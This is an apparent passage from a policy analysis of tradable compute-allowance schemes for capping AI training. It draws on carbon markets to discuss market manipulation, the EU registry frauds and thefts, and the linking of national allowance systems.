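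If A buys x units, B's last remaining unit is worth 30 + x, so that is the price. Each further purchase raises the price of all the units A buys, so one more unit costs A 30 + 2x in total. It is worth 70 − x to A. A therefore stops when

70 − x = 30 + 2x

which gives x = 13.3 and a price of 43.3, instead of the competitive 20 units at 50.

The size of the distortion depends on how many allowances A starts with. In the table, the lost value is the difference between what the 100 units are worth under competition and what they are worth when A uses its power over the price.

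| A starts with | Trade under competition | Trade when A controls the price | Price | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A buys 70 | A buys 46.7 | 26.7 | 544 |
| 50 | A buys 20 | A buys 13.3 | 43.3 | 44 |
| 70 | None | None | 50 | 0 |
| 90 | A sells 20 | A sells 13.3 | 56.7 | 44 |

The third row shows Hahn's result that the distortion disappears only if A receives exactly what it would use in a competitive market. This undermines the idea that negotiators can divide quotas however they like and rely on trade to allocate them efficiently. The right allocation is also hard for the authority to set, because A's efficient use can change. If a software breakthrough raised A's value to 140 − q, its efficient use would rise from 70 to 80, and an allocation of 70 set only months earlier would be too small.

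With several large traders, the market is efficient only if each of them is allocated its efficient amount. Montero points out that the usual model of such a market gives strange results when there are few small traders, because it assumes that the large ones never deal with each other directly. Two states, however, would deal directly. A could buy 20 units from B for a single payment between 800, their value to B, and 1,200, their value to A. This would avoid the waste in Hahn's model, but only if the two could agree on the payment while each exaggerated its position.

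Giving the allowances to thousands of companies would not remove the states' power either. If A's government taxes each imported allowance at 13.3, its companies buy 13.3 units from B at 43.3, just as a single dominant buyer would. The government also collects about 178 in tax and could present the tax as a way to fund safety research.

Banking allowances gives large sellers a further advantage. In an example from Montero, regulators issue a large stock of allowances before tightening the cap. A single seller holding all of them sells them slowly, which raises the initial price by 55% and total costs by 28%. A large buyer facing many small holders lowers the initial price by only about 4%, because the holders expect prices to rise and wait. A state with a large early quota of compute could gain a lot from selling slowly.

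### Raising rivals' costs

*Exclusionary manipulation of markets for pollution rights* (Misiolek and Elder, 1989) added a second motive. A company may buy more allowances than it needs so that its competitors have to pay more for them.

Suppose A starts with its efficient 70 units, so it would not trade in Hahn's model. But each unit it takes from B now brings it an extra 15 in profit from customers B can no longer serve, so A buys 5 more units and the price rises to 55. Giving A exactly what it would use doesn't remove its motive to manipulate the market, as Carlén (2002) explains in *Exclusionary Manipulation of Carbon Permit Markets*. If A starts with 50 units instead, it buys 18.3, which is closer to the efficient 20 than the 13.3 it would buy without the extra profit, so the two kinds of manipulation can partly cancel each other out.

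Laboratory experiments have given conflicting results on how much this matters. In earlier experiments, a dominant firm drove up its rivals' costs much as the theory predicts. Carlén objected that players in those experiments had to settle their allowances before they sold any of their product. When he ran both markets as continuous auctions, in which buyers and sellers could make offers at any time, prices and holdings ended up close to competitive levels. Montero also doubts that the effect would be visible in real trading data. In his numerical example, a firm that dominates both the product market and the allowance market trades the same number of allowances as one that dominates only the allowance market.

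Compute looks more like the earlier experiments. An authority that wanted to prevent dangerous training runs would require developers to hold allowances before a run began, so they could not sell first and settle later. If allowances became too expensive, rivals could not install a filter as polluters can, and developing software that needs less compute takes an unpredictable amount of time.

A company also has less reason to buy up allowances that a rival needs when it has more competitors. If five AI companies are equally matched and A does this to B, B's lost customers may go to any of the other four. A pays for all the allowances but gets about a quarter of the benefit. If A and B are the only companies, A gets all of it. A race to an important breakthrough would give A a stronger reason to buy, since delaying a rival might be worth far more than its customers.

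### Hoarding

In these models, a holder always sells if the price is high enough, but a state that buys allowances for security may not. Suppose a third state joins A and B in the market, buys 20 units and leaves them unused. The price rises from 50 to 60, so the purchase costs 1,200. A's use falls from 70 to 60, and B's falls from 30 to 20. If the third state wanted to slow only A, half of its purchase was wasted on B, and it paid 120 for each unit denied to A. A government that feared A's progress might still consider that cheap compared with weapons.

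Keeping allowances is cheaper than buying them. If B starts with 50 and refuses to sell A the usual 20 units, it gives up a profit of only 200 and can use the units itself. States with large initial quotas could therefore hoard most easily, and a rule against excessive purchases would not affect them.

Some facilities in Los Angeles hoarded allowances only as a precaution, because audits were slow and an inspector might later find a shortfall. If companies and auditors could differ by 10% over how many operations a chip performed, a careful company using 1,000 units of compute would hold allowances for 100 more. If every company did the same, about a tenth of the cap would be out of circulation. Clear counting rules and quick audits would free these allowances without forcing anyone to sell.

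### What markets in computing hours would add

Allowance traders could first estimate prices from the existing market in computing hours and from the rental futures that exchanges were still preparing in late 2026. Suppose an H100 rents for $3.00 an hour in a country with a cap and $2.50 in a similar country without one. The allowance for an hour's use is then worth about 50 cents. At 40% of full speed, an H100 takes about 700,000 hours to perform 10^24 FLOP, so an allowance for that amount should cost about $350,000. A state selling part of its quota could use that figure to avoid underselling it the way Slovakia undersold its Kyoto units.

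Futures would also let a developer fix its costs a year ahead, which would reduce the need to stockpile. But they could make manipulation more profitable. Suppose a price index averages trades covering 100,000 computing hours, and a trader holds futures on 10 million hours that gain when the index rises. If the trader overpays by $1 an hour on 20,000 of those hours, the index rises by 20 cents. The trader spends an extra $20,000 and gains $2 million on the futures. The same method was alleged in California, where a small purchase affected the price of a much larger quantity of something else.

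Economic theory does not settle whether futures restrain large companies. Montero describes one model in which selling ahead makes them compete harder and another in which it makes collusion easier for companies that meet repeatedly. A handful of AI companies and cloud providers would meet repeatedly, as in the second model. Compute futures would therefore be safest if exchanges based them on many independent trades and limited the size of positions, and if one regulator could see holdings of both futures and allowances.

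### Which remedies would work

Kolstad and Wolak recommend regular, anonymous auctions in which all allowances sell at the same price. In Los Angeles, companies negotiated each trade separately, so a generator could pay a high price without raising the price for everyone else. A single price would make overpaying harder to hide and more expensive.

However, an auction does not stop a large buyer from lowering the price by bidding for fewer units than it wants. If the authority auctions all 100 units, A starts with none, which is the worst case in the table above. A can then lower the price from 50 to 26.7, which cuts the authority's revenue from 5,000 to about 2,670. A might even stay out of the auction and buy from the winners afterwards.

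Montero proposes rebates that reduce each bidder's payment to the value the other bidders lose because of its purchases. B would use 80 units if A were not in the market, but uses only 30 when A is. The 50 units B loses were worth between 0 and 50 each to it, or 1,250 in total, so A pays 1,250 for its 70 units instead of 3,500. A has no reason to bid dishonestly, because a lower bid would only lose it units worth more to it than they cost. By the same rule, B pays 1,050. The authority gives up more than half of its revenue to get an efficient result, which might be acceptable if the authority did not depend on the money. But the rebates would not stop a state from winning every unit if it truly valued keeping compute from its rivals at 200 a unit.

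Limits on allowance holdings would make that kind of purchase harder, and would also make it harder for a company to raise its rivals' costs. They would not have prevented the alleged strategy in California because, as Montero notes, a generator did not need a large share of the allowances to carry it out.

A price ceiling would limit the gain from every kind of manipulation, but it might cause the cap to be exceeded. The ceiling might also apply much of the time. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Borenstein, Bushnell and colleagues (2015) studied California's greenhouse gas market before it opened. They found that the uncertainty in emissions was large compared with the change any politically acceptable price could produce, and concluded that administrative rules were very likely to set the price. Demand for compute is at least as hard to predict, so the authority should choose a ceiling it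 could tolerate for years.

Better reporting would be a cheap improvement. In the summer of 2000, one Los Angeles facility asked three brokers for a quote, and other traders mistook the requests for three buyers. Some companies blamed the incident for part of the price rise. Others told EPA that brokers had hoarded allowances and traded among themselves to create the appearance of demand, although the brokers said they only brought buyers and sellers together. The reforms of 2001 required companies to register trades promptly. The authority would also need to know the circumstances of each trade, because most of the volume in RECLAIM was transferred without a recorded price, often between facilities with the same owner.

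In a compute market, publishing buyers' names would reveal who was preparing a large training run and help colluding companies check on one another. The authority could publish prices and volumes within a day and keep the names for its own investigators. Kolstad and Wolak needed the buyers' names in the Los Angeles records to compare what different kinds of company had paid.

### Antitrust law

AI companies might prefer to set up a cap themselves instead of waiting for governments. That would expose them to antitrust suits in the United States. Courts normally treat an agreement among competitors to limit output as illegal whatever its purpose, and customers who sue and win can recover three times their losses. If five developers agreed on a total amount of compute and traded shares of it, a customer could call the scheme a cartel and use the registry as evidence. A cap imposed by law would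 remove most of that risk, but companies would still be liable if they agreed on bids or agreed not to sell to a newcomer.

Antitrust law does much less about a company acting alone. Hahn's buyer stops at 13.3 units without an agreement with anyone, and American law generally lets companies decide how much to buy. Buying allowances to shut out a rival could count as illegal monopolisation, but a plaintiff would have to show that the company had a monopoly or was close to getting one. The authority would therefore need its own rules against manipulation.

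Competition law is even harder to apply to governments. In 2021 a US appeals court dismissed a price-fixing case against Chinese makers of vitamin C because Chinese law had required them to coordinate their export prices and quantities. A developer that withheld allowances on its government's orders could try the same defence, so the treaty itself would have to limit withholding.

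## Fraud and theft in the European carbon registry

Limits on holdings and rules against manipulation depend on a registry that correctly records who owns each allowance. Between 2008 and 2011, criminals used the registries of the EU Emissions Trading System, Europe's carbon market, for tax fraud and theft. In the same period, one government resold credits that companies had already used.

### An allowance as a ledger entry

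When the market opened in 2005, each member state ran its own electronic registry. Every factory or power station in the scheme had an account there, and almost anyone else could open one to trade. A central log run by the European Commission checked and recorded each transfer, including transfers between countries.

*Armstrong DLW GmbH v Winnington Networks Ltd* (2012), an English High Court judgment on one of the thefts, explains that allowances "only exist online". Each has its own number but no paper certificate, so a thief needed only to log in to an account to sell the allowances in it. Britain's registry accepted a password only from a computer with a digital certificate installed, but Germany's had no such requirement in January 2010. An allowance was worth the same in any registry, so thieves could look for the registry with the weakest security.

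### The tax fraud

The most expensive fraud exploited value-added tax (VAT) and did not require breaking into any account. A trader who bought allowances from another EU country paid no VAT on the purchase, but charged VAT when selling them at home and owed that money to the tax office. Fraudsters kept the tax and disappeared. If an allowance cost €15 and the tax rate was 20%, they made €3 on each allowance sold, and they could repeat the fraud with the same allowances.

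Europol, the EU police agency, estimated in *Carbon Credit fraud causes more than 5 billion euros damage* (2009) that fraud had cost governments about €5 billion in 18 months and made up as much as 90% of trading in some countries. Trading volumes began to look suspicious in late 2008 and peaked in May 2009.

EUbusiness' *Tax fraud loses EU carbon trading billions* reports that trading fell by up to 90% in France, the Netherlands, Britain and Spain after they changed their tax rules. But the fraud moved from France to the Netherlands and Britain, then to Germany and Italy, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *How major banks turned a blind eye to the theft of billions* (2019). In March 2010 the EU allowed all member states to make the buyer pay the tax directly to the government, so that the seller never holds it. Europol (2010) reported that police arrested more than 100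 people that year. A German court later jailed a former Deutsche Bank sales manager for three years.

The fraud made the market look far busier than it was, but it did not raise emissions, because every transfer was genuine and the number of allowances stayed the same. If governments taxed sales of compute allowances, they could avoid this fraud by collecting the tax from buyers from the start.

### Phishing and reused credits in 2010

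On 28 January 2010, an employee of Armstrong, a flooring manufacturer in Germany, answered an email that appeared to come from the German registry and gave away the company's account details. Within hours, the sender had moved 1,000 of Armstrong's allowances to Denmark and 21,000 to Winnington, a British trading company. *Armstrong v Winnington* (2012), a briefing on the case from the law firm Clifford Chance, reports that Winnington paid €267,645 for the 21,000 allowances, or about €12.75 each. Winnington resold them almost immediately for a profit of €4,855.

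Hungary caused a different problem in March by selling credits that its companies had already surrendered to cover their emissions. The credits came from emission-cutting projects in developing countries. Instead of retiring them, the government set aside an equal number of its Kyoto units. This was profitable because the credits sold for more than Kyoto units, of which Hungary had a large surplus. ENN, an environmental news site, put the sale at about 800,000 credits, while Probe International (2010) reported 1.7 million for nearly €20 million.

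The credits were meant for Japan. *The recycled CER cabaret*, by the Hungarian research centre REKK, reports that Hungary's contract barred them from returning to the EU market, but that some came back through later sales. BlueNext, a Paris exchange, stopped trading this type of credit for several days when it found used ones (Chestney, 2010). Deutsche Bank had just paid €5.74 million for 492,000 used credits. It sued the seller, arguing that the credits were worthless. The High Court judgment in *Deutsche Bank AG v Total Global Steel Ltd* (2012) notes that the checks in the original registry rules did not test whether a company had already surrendered a credit.

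Reuse threatened the cap because a reused credit covers two tonnes, while a stolen allowance still covers only one. Hungary's set-aside came out of the country's surplus, so it did not make up for the second tonne. In a compute market, no government should be able to bring surrendered allowances back into use.

### The thefts that closed the market

In November 2010 thieves took about 1.6 million allowances, worth roughly €24 million, from the Romanian account of Holcim, a Swiss cement company. About 600,000 were found. Holcim later sued the European Commission, unsuccessfully, for refusing to block trade in the rest or reveal where they had gone.

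Further attacks hit registries in Austria, the Czech Republic, Greece, Poland and Estonia in January 2011, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 market suspended following online attacks* (2011). On Tuesday 18 January, a Czech trading company lost about 475,000 allowances worth €7 million, The Wall Street Journal (2011) reported. The Commission estimated that more than two million allowances were stolen in total, worth about €28 million. The thieves resold allowances within minutes, before anyone noticed the theft on Wednesday morning, according to Ecosystem Marketplace's *EU Says Emissions Allowance Theft Near $40 Million* (2011).

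At 7 p.m. that Wednesday, the European Commission suspended transfers in every national registry. Its *Announcement of transitional measure* (2011) made exceptions for issuing and surrendering allowances, so companies could still comply with the cap. Each registry had to pass a security review before it could reopen. Germany's was among the first to reopen, on 4 February.

The suspension closed the spot market, where buyers receive allowances immediately. Most carbon trading could continue because it was in futures and other derivatives, with delivery months away. A similar closure in a compute market would be much more disruptive for a developer waiting for allowances to start a training run.

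### Who owns a stolen allowance?

Armstrong sued Winnington for the value of 21,000 allowances stolen from Armstrong's account. Both companies were victims of the same thief, and Winnington no longer had the allowances. The judge treated the allowances as a form of property. He ruled that the thief had gained a kind of legal title by taking control of the account, but held the allowances on trust for Armstrong. Winnington was therefore liable if it knew enough to make accepting them unconscionable.

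Winnington asked the seller for identity documents and received only some of them. It also asked the seller to confirm that it owned the account sending the allowances, but got no answer and paid anyway. The judge found that Winnington had either deliberately ignored the risk of theft or recklessly failed to ask the questions an honest buyer would have asked, and ruled for Armstrong.

Clifford Chance criticises the judge's reasoning. Under a long-standing rule of English law, a seller cannot pass on better title than they have, so a thief should have no title to pass on. The judge did not discuss this rule or settle what type of property an allowance is. German law might have governed a theft from a German account, but neither side raised the point.

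EU law now gives ownership of an allowance to anyone who buys it in good faith, even if the seller stole it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/1122* (2019) sets out this protection, replacing earlier rules to the same effect. The registry entry is sufficient evidence of ownership, and nobody can undo a completed transfer. The victim can still sue for damages or for the return of an equivalent allowance, and a court can order a new transfer. But if every later buyer was honest and the thief cannot be found, the victim bears the loss.

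This rule helps a large market because buyers don't have to investigate the history of every allowance, and it gives companies a strong reason to guard their passwords. It is harder on a victim whose registry was at fault. After the January thefts, the Czech power company CEZ (2011) demanded that the registry's operator restore its missing allowances.

### The reforms

The EU had decided in 2009 to merge the national registries, but the Commission did not move the accounts into the single Union Registry until June 2012. The table lists the main reforms and the weakness each one addressed.

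| Reform | How it works | Weakness it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Union Registry | The Commission runs one system for all countries | Uneven security between national registries |
| Identity checks | Administrators verify documents and may refuse applicants linked to fraud | Easy access for tax fraudsters and thieves |
| Two-person approval | One person starts a transfer and another approves it through a separate channel | One stolen password was enough |
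| Delayed transfers | Transfers to unfamiliar accounts wait at least until noon on the next working day | Thieves resold allowances before victims noticed |
| Trusted accounts | Transfers are immediate only to accounts on the holder's list, and additions take until the fourth working day | Same weakness, without slowing routine trade |
| Ban on reusing credits | The registry rejects surrendered credits | Hungary's resale |
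| Tax paid by the buyer | The seller never holds the tax | VAT fraud |
| Financial-market rules | Rules on market abuse cover spot trades as well as derivatives | Little supervision of spot trading |

The delay might have stopped the Czech theft. The thieves moved the allowances at about 11 a.m. on Tuesday. Under the current rules, the registry would have immediately notified all the account's representatives and completed the transfer at noon on Wednesday. The company could have cancelled it until 10 a.m. that day.

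The European Court of Auditors' *Integrita a uplatňovanie systému EU ETS* (2015) found that the reforms had brought major improvements and that reported incidents had fallen sharply. But national administrators still decided who could open an account, and some checked much less carefully than others. They rarely refused anyone (the auditors heard of only three cases), and the EU had no permanent list of those refused. Nearly a third of member states had not adopted the tax reform.

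The auditors also found that nobody was looking for suspicious transfers across the EU. National administrators could not see other countries' data. The Commission had all the data, but it was limited by confidentiality rules and had no legal power to monitor trading. Its climate department had written in its report for 2013 that it could not give reasonable assurance that the registry would withstand future attacks.

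Some rules have since become stricter. A 2023 amendment lets the Commission restrict transfers above a certain size to trusted accounts. The Commission must also report to national administrators every two years on how each country checks its account holders.

### What theft would mean for compute

A company that planned to break a compute cap might run its chips without allowances, but stolen allowances would be useful if inspectors compared the size of a run with the company's registry balance. The run would then look legal until the victim noticed the theft. Checking that registry entries match the chips in use is a separate problem.

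In a carbon market, the authority can repair most of the damage from a theft later. Suppose A and B each receive 50 allowances a year. A thief sells A 20 of B's allowances, and A uses 70 units in the first year while B uses 30. The next year, the authority takes 20 from A's quota and gives them to B. A then uses 30 and B uses 70, so each has used 100 over the two years. For carbon dioxide, the result is almost the same as if the theft had never happened. This correction would come too late for compute, because A would have trained its 70-unit model a year early and could have copied it anywhere. Replacing B's allowances in the first year would be worse, because total use that year would rise to 120.

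The authority therefore needs to detect thefts before anyone uses the allowances. The European delay of a day or two would not be enough, since the largest known data centre could finish a major training run in that time. The authority could make developers assign allowances to a large run two weeks before it begins. The registry would notify the previous owners, who would have those two weeks to object.

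A two-week wait is a small delay for a run that takes months to plan, but it could be expensive for a developer caught unprepared. Leaving 1.5 million H100s idle for two weeks would waste about $1.5 billion if they rent for $3 an hour each. The developer could reduce the loss by using the chips for work its other allowances cover. The wait would also make leases of a few days useless for large runs. Smaller jobs would not need a waiting period, because companies could settle their allowances at the end of the year, as they do for carbon.

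Some precautions are easier in a small market. With a few dozen holders, administrators could know every authorised representative personally and confirm each large transfer by telephone. But each theft could take a much larger share of the supply. The two million allowances stolen in January 2011 were about 0.1% of a year's supply. If ten companies shared a compute cap equally, a thief who emptied one account would take 10% of the cap.

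Reversing a transfer is practical only before the allowances are used. Once A has used B's 20 allowances, it would have to buy replacements, and in a market this small there might be none for sale. A sensible compromise would be to make transfers reversible until the buyer's run begins and final after that. Buyers would bear the risk of theft during the waiting period, but could protect themselves by withholding payment. If a theft was discovered after the run began, an insurance fund could compensate the victim with money instead of new allowances, which would raise the cap. Money might satisfy a company, but not a state whose rival had used the allowances to train a model.

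The right to reverse a transfer would also tempt sellers who regretted a deal to claim that their allowances had been stolen. In the EU, a company that cancels a transfer because it suspects fraud must report the matter to the police. Rival states have no common police force, so they would need to agree on an arbitrator in advance.

### Who would run the registry?

The European model depends on institutions that the United States and China do not share. The European Commission operates the registry, national administrators control the accounts, and each account falls under the law of its administrator's country. A company can go to court if an administrator treats it unfairly. Neither country would let the other operate the only ledger, because the operator could freeze accounts, alter balances or see who was preparing a large run.

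Each state could keep a full copy of the registry, but if both states had to approve every transfer, either could block any purchase it disliked. A neutral body with a third copy would help if any two of the three could approve a transfer. Suppose each operator has a 5% chance of approving a false transfer and a 5% chance of blocking a valid one, and that their errors are independent.

| Who must approve | Chance of approving a false transfer | Chance of blocking a valid one |
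|---|---|---|
| One operator | 5% | 5% |
| Both states | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Any two of the two states and a neutral body | 0.7% | 0.7% |

The advantage shrinks if all three use the same software, since one flaw could then affect every copy. The neutral body would decide whenever the two states disagreed, so the states would fight over who ran it. The UN climate secretariat did a similar job under the Kyoto Protocol, running a central log that checked transfers between national registries, but the units being transferred had little military significance.

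The two states would also need joint control over who can open an account. The European auditors worried that criminals would seek out countries with lax checks. A state in a compute agreement might keep its checks lax on purpose, so that its companies could exceed the limits by hiding holdings behind shell companies. Both states should be able to see who owns each account holder and to challenge a new account before it opens.

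The power to suspend accounts would be the most dangerous to leave with one side. A European administrator can suspend an account for up to four weeks on reasonable suspicion of serious crime, and a financial intelligence unit can extend the suspension. An American administrator with the same power could stop a Chinese company's training run by alleging fraud. To limit the harm, the EU requires the administrator to surrender allowances on a suspended company's behalf if the company asks shortly before the annual deadline. A compute treaty could similarly let a suspended company use the allowances it undisputedly owned but not sell them.

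## Linking separate carbon markets and joining national compute systems

If the United States and China could not agree on a shared registry, they might open separate compute markets and connect them later. Governments have connected carbon markets through linking, which lets companies in one market surrender allowances issued in another. In a full link, companies in both markets can do this.

### The gain and the temptation

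Suppose allowances cost 100 in one system, North, and 40 in another, South. Each has a cap of 50 units. When a system's companies already use q units, one more is worth 150 − q in North and 90 − q in South. Once the systems link, North's companies buy 30 allowances from South's, which brings both prices to 70. They pay 2,100 for these allowances, which are worth 2,550 to them and 1,650 to South's companies. Each side gains 450, and total use stays at 100 units.

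Some groups inside each system lose. South's companies now pay 70 for an allowance that used to cost 40. If North's government auctions its 50 allowances, it collects 3,500 instead of 5,000. *A Guide to Linking Emissions Trading Systems* (Santikarn, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that a planned link with the EU was forecast to cost Australia's government A$3–5 billion a year in this way.

Linking also gives governments a reason to issue more allowances. If South raises its cap from 50 to 70 without a link, its price falls to 20 and its auction revenue drops from 2,000 to 1,400. With a link, the price falls only from 70 to 60, and South's revenue rises from 3,500 to 4,200. Total use rises to 120, and half of the increase takes place in North, where the cap hasn't changed and auction revenue falls to 3,000.

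Santikarn and colleagues treat this as a theoretical risk. The north-eastern American states in the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a shared carbon market, have lowered their cap at every review so far. But they set it jointly, whereas California and Québec set theirs separately, as do the EU and Switzerland. Rival states linking compute markets would need to write every member's cap into the agreement.

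### One-way and restricted links

In a one-way link, North accepts South's allowances but South does not accept North's. If the price is 100 in North and 40 in South, the result is the same as with a full link. The two differ only if South's price rises above North's, when trade stops instead of reversing. Norway had a one-way link to the EU market before joining it.

In principle, the buying government can set up such a link without the seller's approval, as long as outsiders can open accounts in the seller's registry. A state with an open compute registry could therefore lose allowances to foreign buyers and face higher prices without having agreed to the link.

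Governments can also restrict a link by limiting imports or by setting an exchange rate between the two kinds of allowance. The table shows both restrictions applied to North and South.

| Rule | North uses | South uses | Total | Price in North | Price in South | Gain from trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No link | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Full link | 80 | 20 | 100 | 70 | 70 | 900 |
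| North imports at most 10 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 90 | 50 | 500 |
| 1 North allowance = 2 South | 54 | 42 | 96 | 96 | 48 | 40 |
| 1 North allowance = 3 South | 48 | 56 | 104 | 102 | 34 | 20 |

The import limit keeps more than half of the gain and does not change the total. It also leaves a price gap of 40, so whoever holds the right to import 10 allowances earns 400. North's government could auction that right.

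Exchange rates are more dangerous because they change total compute use. At a rate of two, South gives up 8 units so that North can use 4 more, and total use falls by 4. At a rate of three, trade reverses because a North allowance costs 100 but replaces three South allowances worth 120 in total. North sells 2 allowances and South uses 6 more units, so their combined use exceeds their combined caps by 4. A government that picked three instead of two to discourage imports would therefore increase total use.

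A discount that applies in only one direction avoids this. North could require three South allowances per unit, while South counted each North allowance as one unit. At these prices nobody would trade. But Santikarn and colleagues warn that this implies one partner's units are worth less, which could cause political trouble.

### California, Québec and Ontario

California and Québec planned their carbon markets together, working with other states and provinces from 2008 on a common design that the group published in 2010. They signed a linking agreement in 2013 and linked the markets in 2014.

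Officials sorted the rules into three groups. Rules for auctions and registry transfers had to be identical, rules for measuring emissions had to produce similar results, and a few others, such as those on credits for early cuts, could stay different. The partners share a registry and hold joint auctions through a non-profit company. The company's whole budget for 2018 was $4.65 million, so running a linked market need not cost much.

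Ontario opened its own market in 2017 and joined the link in January 2018. That summer the Progressive Conservatives won the provincial election after promising to end the scheme. On 3 July, six months after Ontario had joined the link, the new government revoked the rules, banned Ontario companies from trading and froze their accounts, without giving its partners formal notice.

Ontario allowances already in Californian or Québec accounts stayed valid, but those in Ontario accounts could not be transferred out. Ontario later cancelled them and compensated only some holders. Koch, an American company, had paid about US$30 million for allowances at an Ontario auction that May. In 2024 a tribunal under the North American trade agreement dismissed Koch's claim, ruling that the allowances were not an investment the agreement protected.

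New Jersey's exit from RGGI was much more orderly. The governor announced it in May 2011, and the state left at the end of a compliance period. The nine remaining states cut their joint cap from 188 to 165 million short tons to account for its absence, and kept accepting New Jersey's allowances.

In October 2019 the Trump administration sued California over its link with Québec. The US Constitution bars states from making treaties and requires the consent of Congress for compacts with foreign powers. The administration argued that the agreement broke both rules and interfered with foreign policy. A federal court rejected the treaty and compact claims in March 2020 and the foreign policy claim that July. The government appealed, then dropped the case in 2021 under President Biden.

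California had drafted the agreement so that it was not a binding treaty, which helped it survive in court. But loose terms also make it easy for a partner to leave, as Ontario did. A state that linked its compute market to a foreign one would face the same choice, and a court might be less tolerant of the link, since compute has more to do with national security than carbon does.

### Switzerland, Australia and Britain

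The EU and Switzerland took about twelve years to link their carbon markets. They began exploratory talks in 2008 and held seven formal rounds between 2011 and 2015. Most of the technical work concerned aviation, registries, security and auctions. The longest interruption began in 2014, when talks stopped after Swiss voters backed limits on immigration. The two sides signed in 2017, and the link opened in 2020. A joint committee manages the link and decides unanimously, and either side can take a dispute to arbitration.

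Australia and the EU moved faster, but their link never took effect. They started talks in 2011 and in August 2012 announced a plan to let Australian companies use EU allowances from July 2015, with a full link from July 2018. Australia agreed to drop its price floor and limit its use of Kyoto units, and changed its law that November. It then elected a government that abolished its carbon market in 2014. No allowances had moved between the two markets, so there were no transfers to reverse, but Australia had already given up its price floor and cancelled some spending because it expected lower revenue.

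Britain belonged to the EU carbon market until the end of 2020 and opened its own in 2021. The two sides committed to linking the two markets in May 2025 and concluded negotiations on 20 November 2026. They hope to open the link on 1 January 2028, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK-EU ETS linking agreement* (2026). Companies can first surrender either kind of allowance at the 30 September 2028 deadline, which covers emissions in 2027.

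Britain is making most of the changes. It will follow EU rules as they develop, with a right to help shape them. It will phase out free allowances for some industries on the EU's timetable and scrap the minimum price at its auctions. Ship & Bunker's *UK and EU Agree to Link Emissions Trading Schemes* (2026) quotes the official reason, that a minimum price in "only one part of a linked market" would be impractical. Companies could buy cheaper allowances from the other part.

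In return, Britain expects an exemption from the EU's carbon border charge, which covers about £6.5 billion of British exports. British companies will probably pay more for allowances. Just before the deal, an allowance cost about £60 in Britain and €82 in the EU, according to Reuters' *What are the UK and EU carbon markets* (2026), and in the first half of 2026 the British price averaged 21.8% less than the EU price.

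The deal still needs legislation and a connection between the registries. When the department announced it, the government had not yet published the legal text, which will include the terms for ending the link. Those terms may matter, because the leader of the opposition wants to abolish Britain's carbon levies.

Most linked carbon markets belong to neighbours that already trusted one another, but elections or unrelated disputes delayed or ended several links. The United States and China would start with far less trust and many more disputes if they tried to join their compute systems.

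### Counting each cut once

When allowances cross a border, both countries may try to claim the same emission cut. Article 6.2 of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, deals with this when countries transfer cuts to meet their national targets. The seller adds the transferred tonnes to its reported emissions, and the buyer subtracts them from its own. These entries are called corresponding adjustments, and governments agreed on detailed rules for them in 2021.

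For example, country X has a target of 100 tonnes and country Y a target of 90. X emits 110 tonnes and buys 10 tonnes of cuts from Y, which lowers X's adjusted figure to 100. If Y emits 90 tonnes and makes no adjustment, both countries can claim to have met their targets, although together they emit 200 tonnes against a combined target of 190. If Y adds the 10 tonnes it sold to its own figure, that figure rises to 100 and Y misses its target. To sell 10 tonnes and still comply, Y must cut its emissions to 80.

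Linked carbon markets can adjust for transfers once per period, using the net flow of allowances between them. The EU–Swiss and California–Québec–Ontario agreements both mention accounting for these flows. The adjustment prevents double counting, but it does not stop a country with a generous target from selling "hot air", meaning surplus allowances that don't come from actual emissions cuts, as surplus countries did under Kyoto.

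A compute treaty would need the same bookkeeping. If the United States and China each have a quota of 50 units and American companies buy 20 Chinese allowances, inspectors may find 70 units of use in the United States and 30 in China. After the adjustment, each country's recorded use is 50 units. Without it, the United States would appear to be cheating, and China would appear to have 20 units to spare.

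The states would also need a common rule for chips kept abroad. If the American system counted chips by owner and the European system by location, an American company running chips in Norway would owe two allowances for each unit, and a European company running chips in Ohio would owe none.

### Joining American, Chinese and European compute markets

Carbon markets all measure emissions in tonnes, but compute markets that developed separately might use different units. For example, an American allowance might cover a million hours on an H100, while a Chinese one covers 10^24 FLOP. In a million hours at 40% of full speed, an H100 would perform about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, so negotiators might set an exchange rate of 1.4 Chinese allowances to one American allowance.

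That rate would be correct on average but wrong for almost every company. An American developer whose chips run at 60% of full speed could buy 1.4 Chinese allowances, exchange them for a million hours and perform 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer at 20% could perform only half as many operations as the Chinese allowances originally covered, and would have less reason to buy. Trade would therefore favour the companies for which the rate was too generous, and the total number of operations would rise. Revising the rate every year would not solve this, because the differences between companies would remain. The states would do better to agree on a common unit.

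A weak penalty in one system also affects the systems linked to it. Suppose South fines its companies 60 for each missing allowance and does not make them cover the shortfall later. The price in both systems falls from 70 to 60, because at any higher price South's companies would sell their allowances to North and pay the fine. North then uses 90 units and South uses 30, for a total of 120, as if South had issued 20 extra allowances. Careless inspection in one country would have a similar effect. Every member would need to charge a high enough penalty and require companies to make up missing allowances.

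Companies can use a third market to get around political restrictions on trade between two others. ICAP's *Linking Emissions Trading Systems* (2023), a briefing from an international forum of governments, describes how two carbon markets can become linked indirectly if both accept credits from the same outside scheme. Two markets can also become indirectly linked if each links to a third. Suppose Europe links its compute market to both the American and the Chinese ones, while the United States bans sales to China. A European company can sell its own allowances to a Chinese developer and replace them with American ones. Although no American allowance reaches China, the country gains as much compute as if it had bought American allowances directly.

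The EU–Swiss agreement partly covers this. If the EU negotiates with another partner, it must keep Switzerland informed, and Switzerland can accept the new link or end its own link with the EU. Business Quarter's *UK–EU carbon agreement targets industrial export costs* (2026) reports that Britain will also recognise Swiss allowances under its deal with the EU. In a compute treaty, the United States and China would probably each want a veto over Europe's link with the other.

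### When a state leaves

If South leaves after selling North 30 allowances, it no longer has to limit its own use to back them and can use 90 units, the most its companies want. If North still honours the allowances, it uses 80 units and the total is 170. If North cancels them, the total is 140, but its companies lose the 2,100 they paid.

When a member left, California, Québec and the RGGI states chose to honour its allowances. The EU, by contrast, arranged in 2018, when Britain might have left without a deal, to mark newly issued British allowances so that it could void them if British companies no longer had to comply. Compute allowances should carry such a mark from the beginning and lapse if their issuer leaves. Buyers would then pay less for allowances from an unreliable state. An independent agent could also hold each payment until the buyer had used the allowance, so that a seller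 who left early would not get the money.

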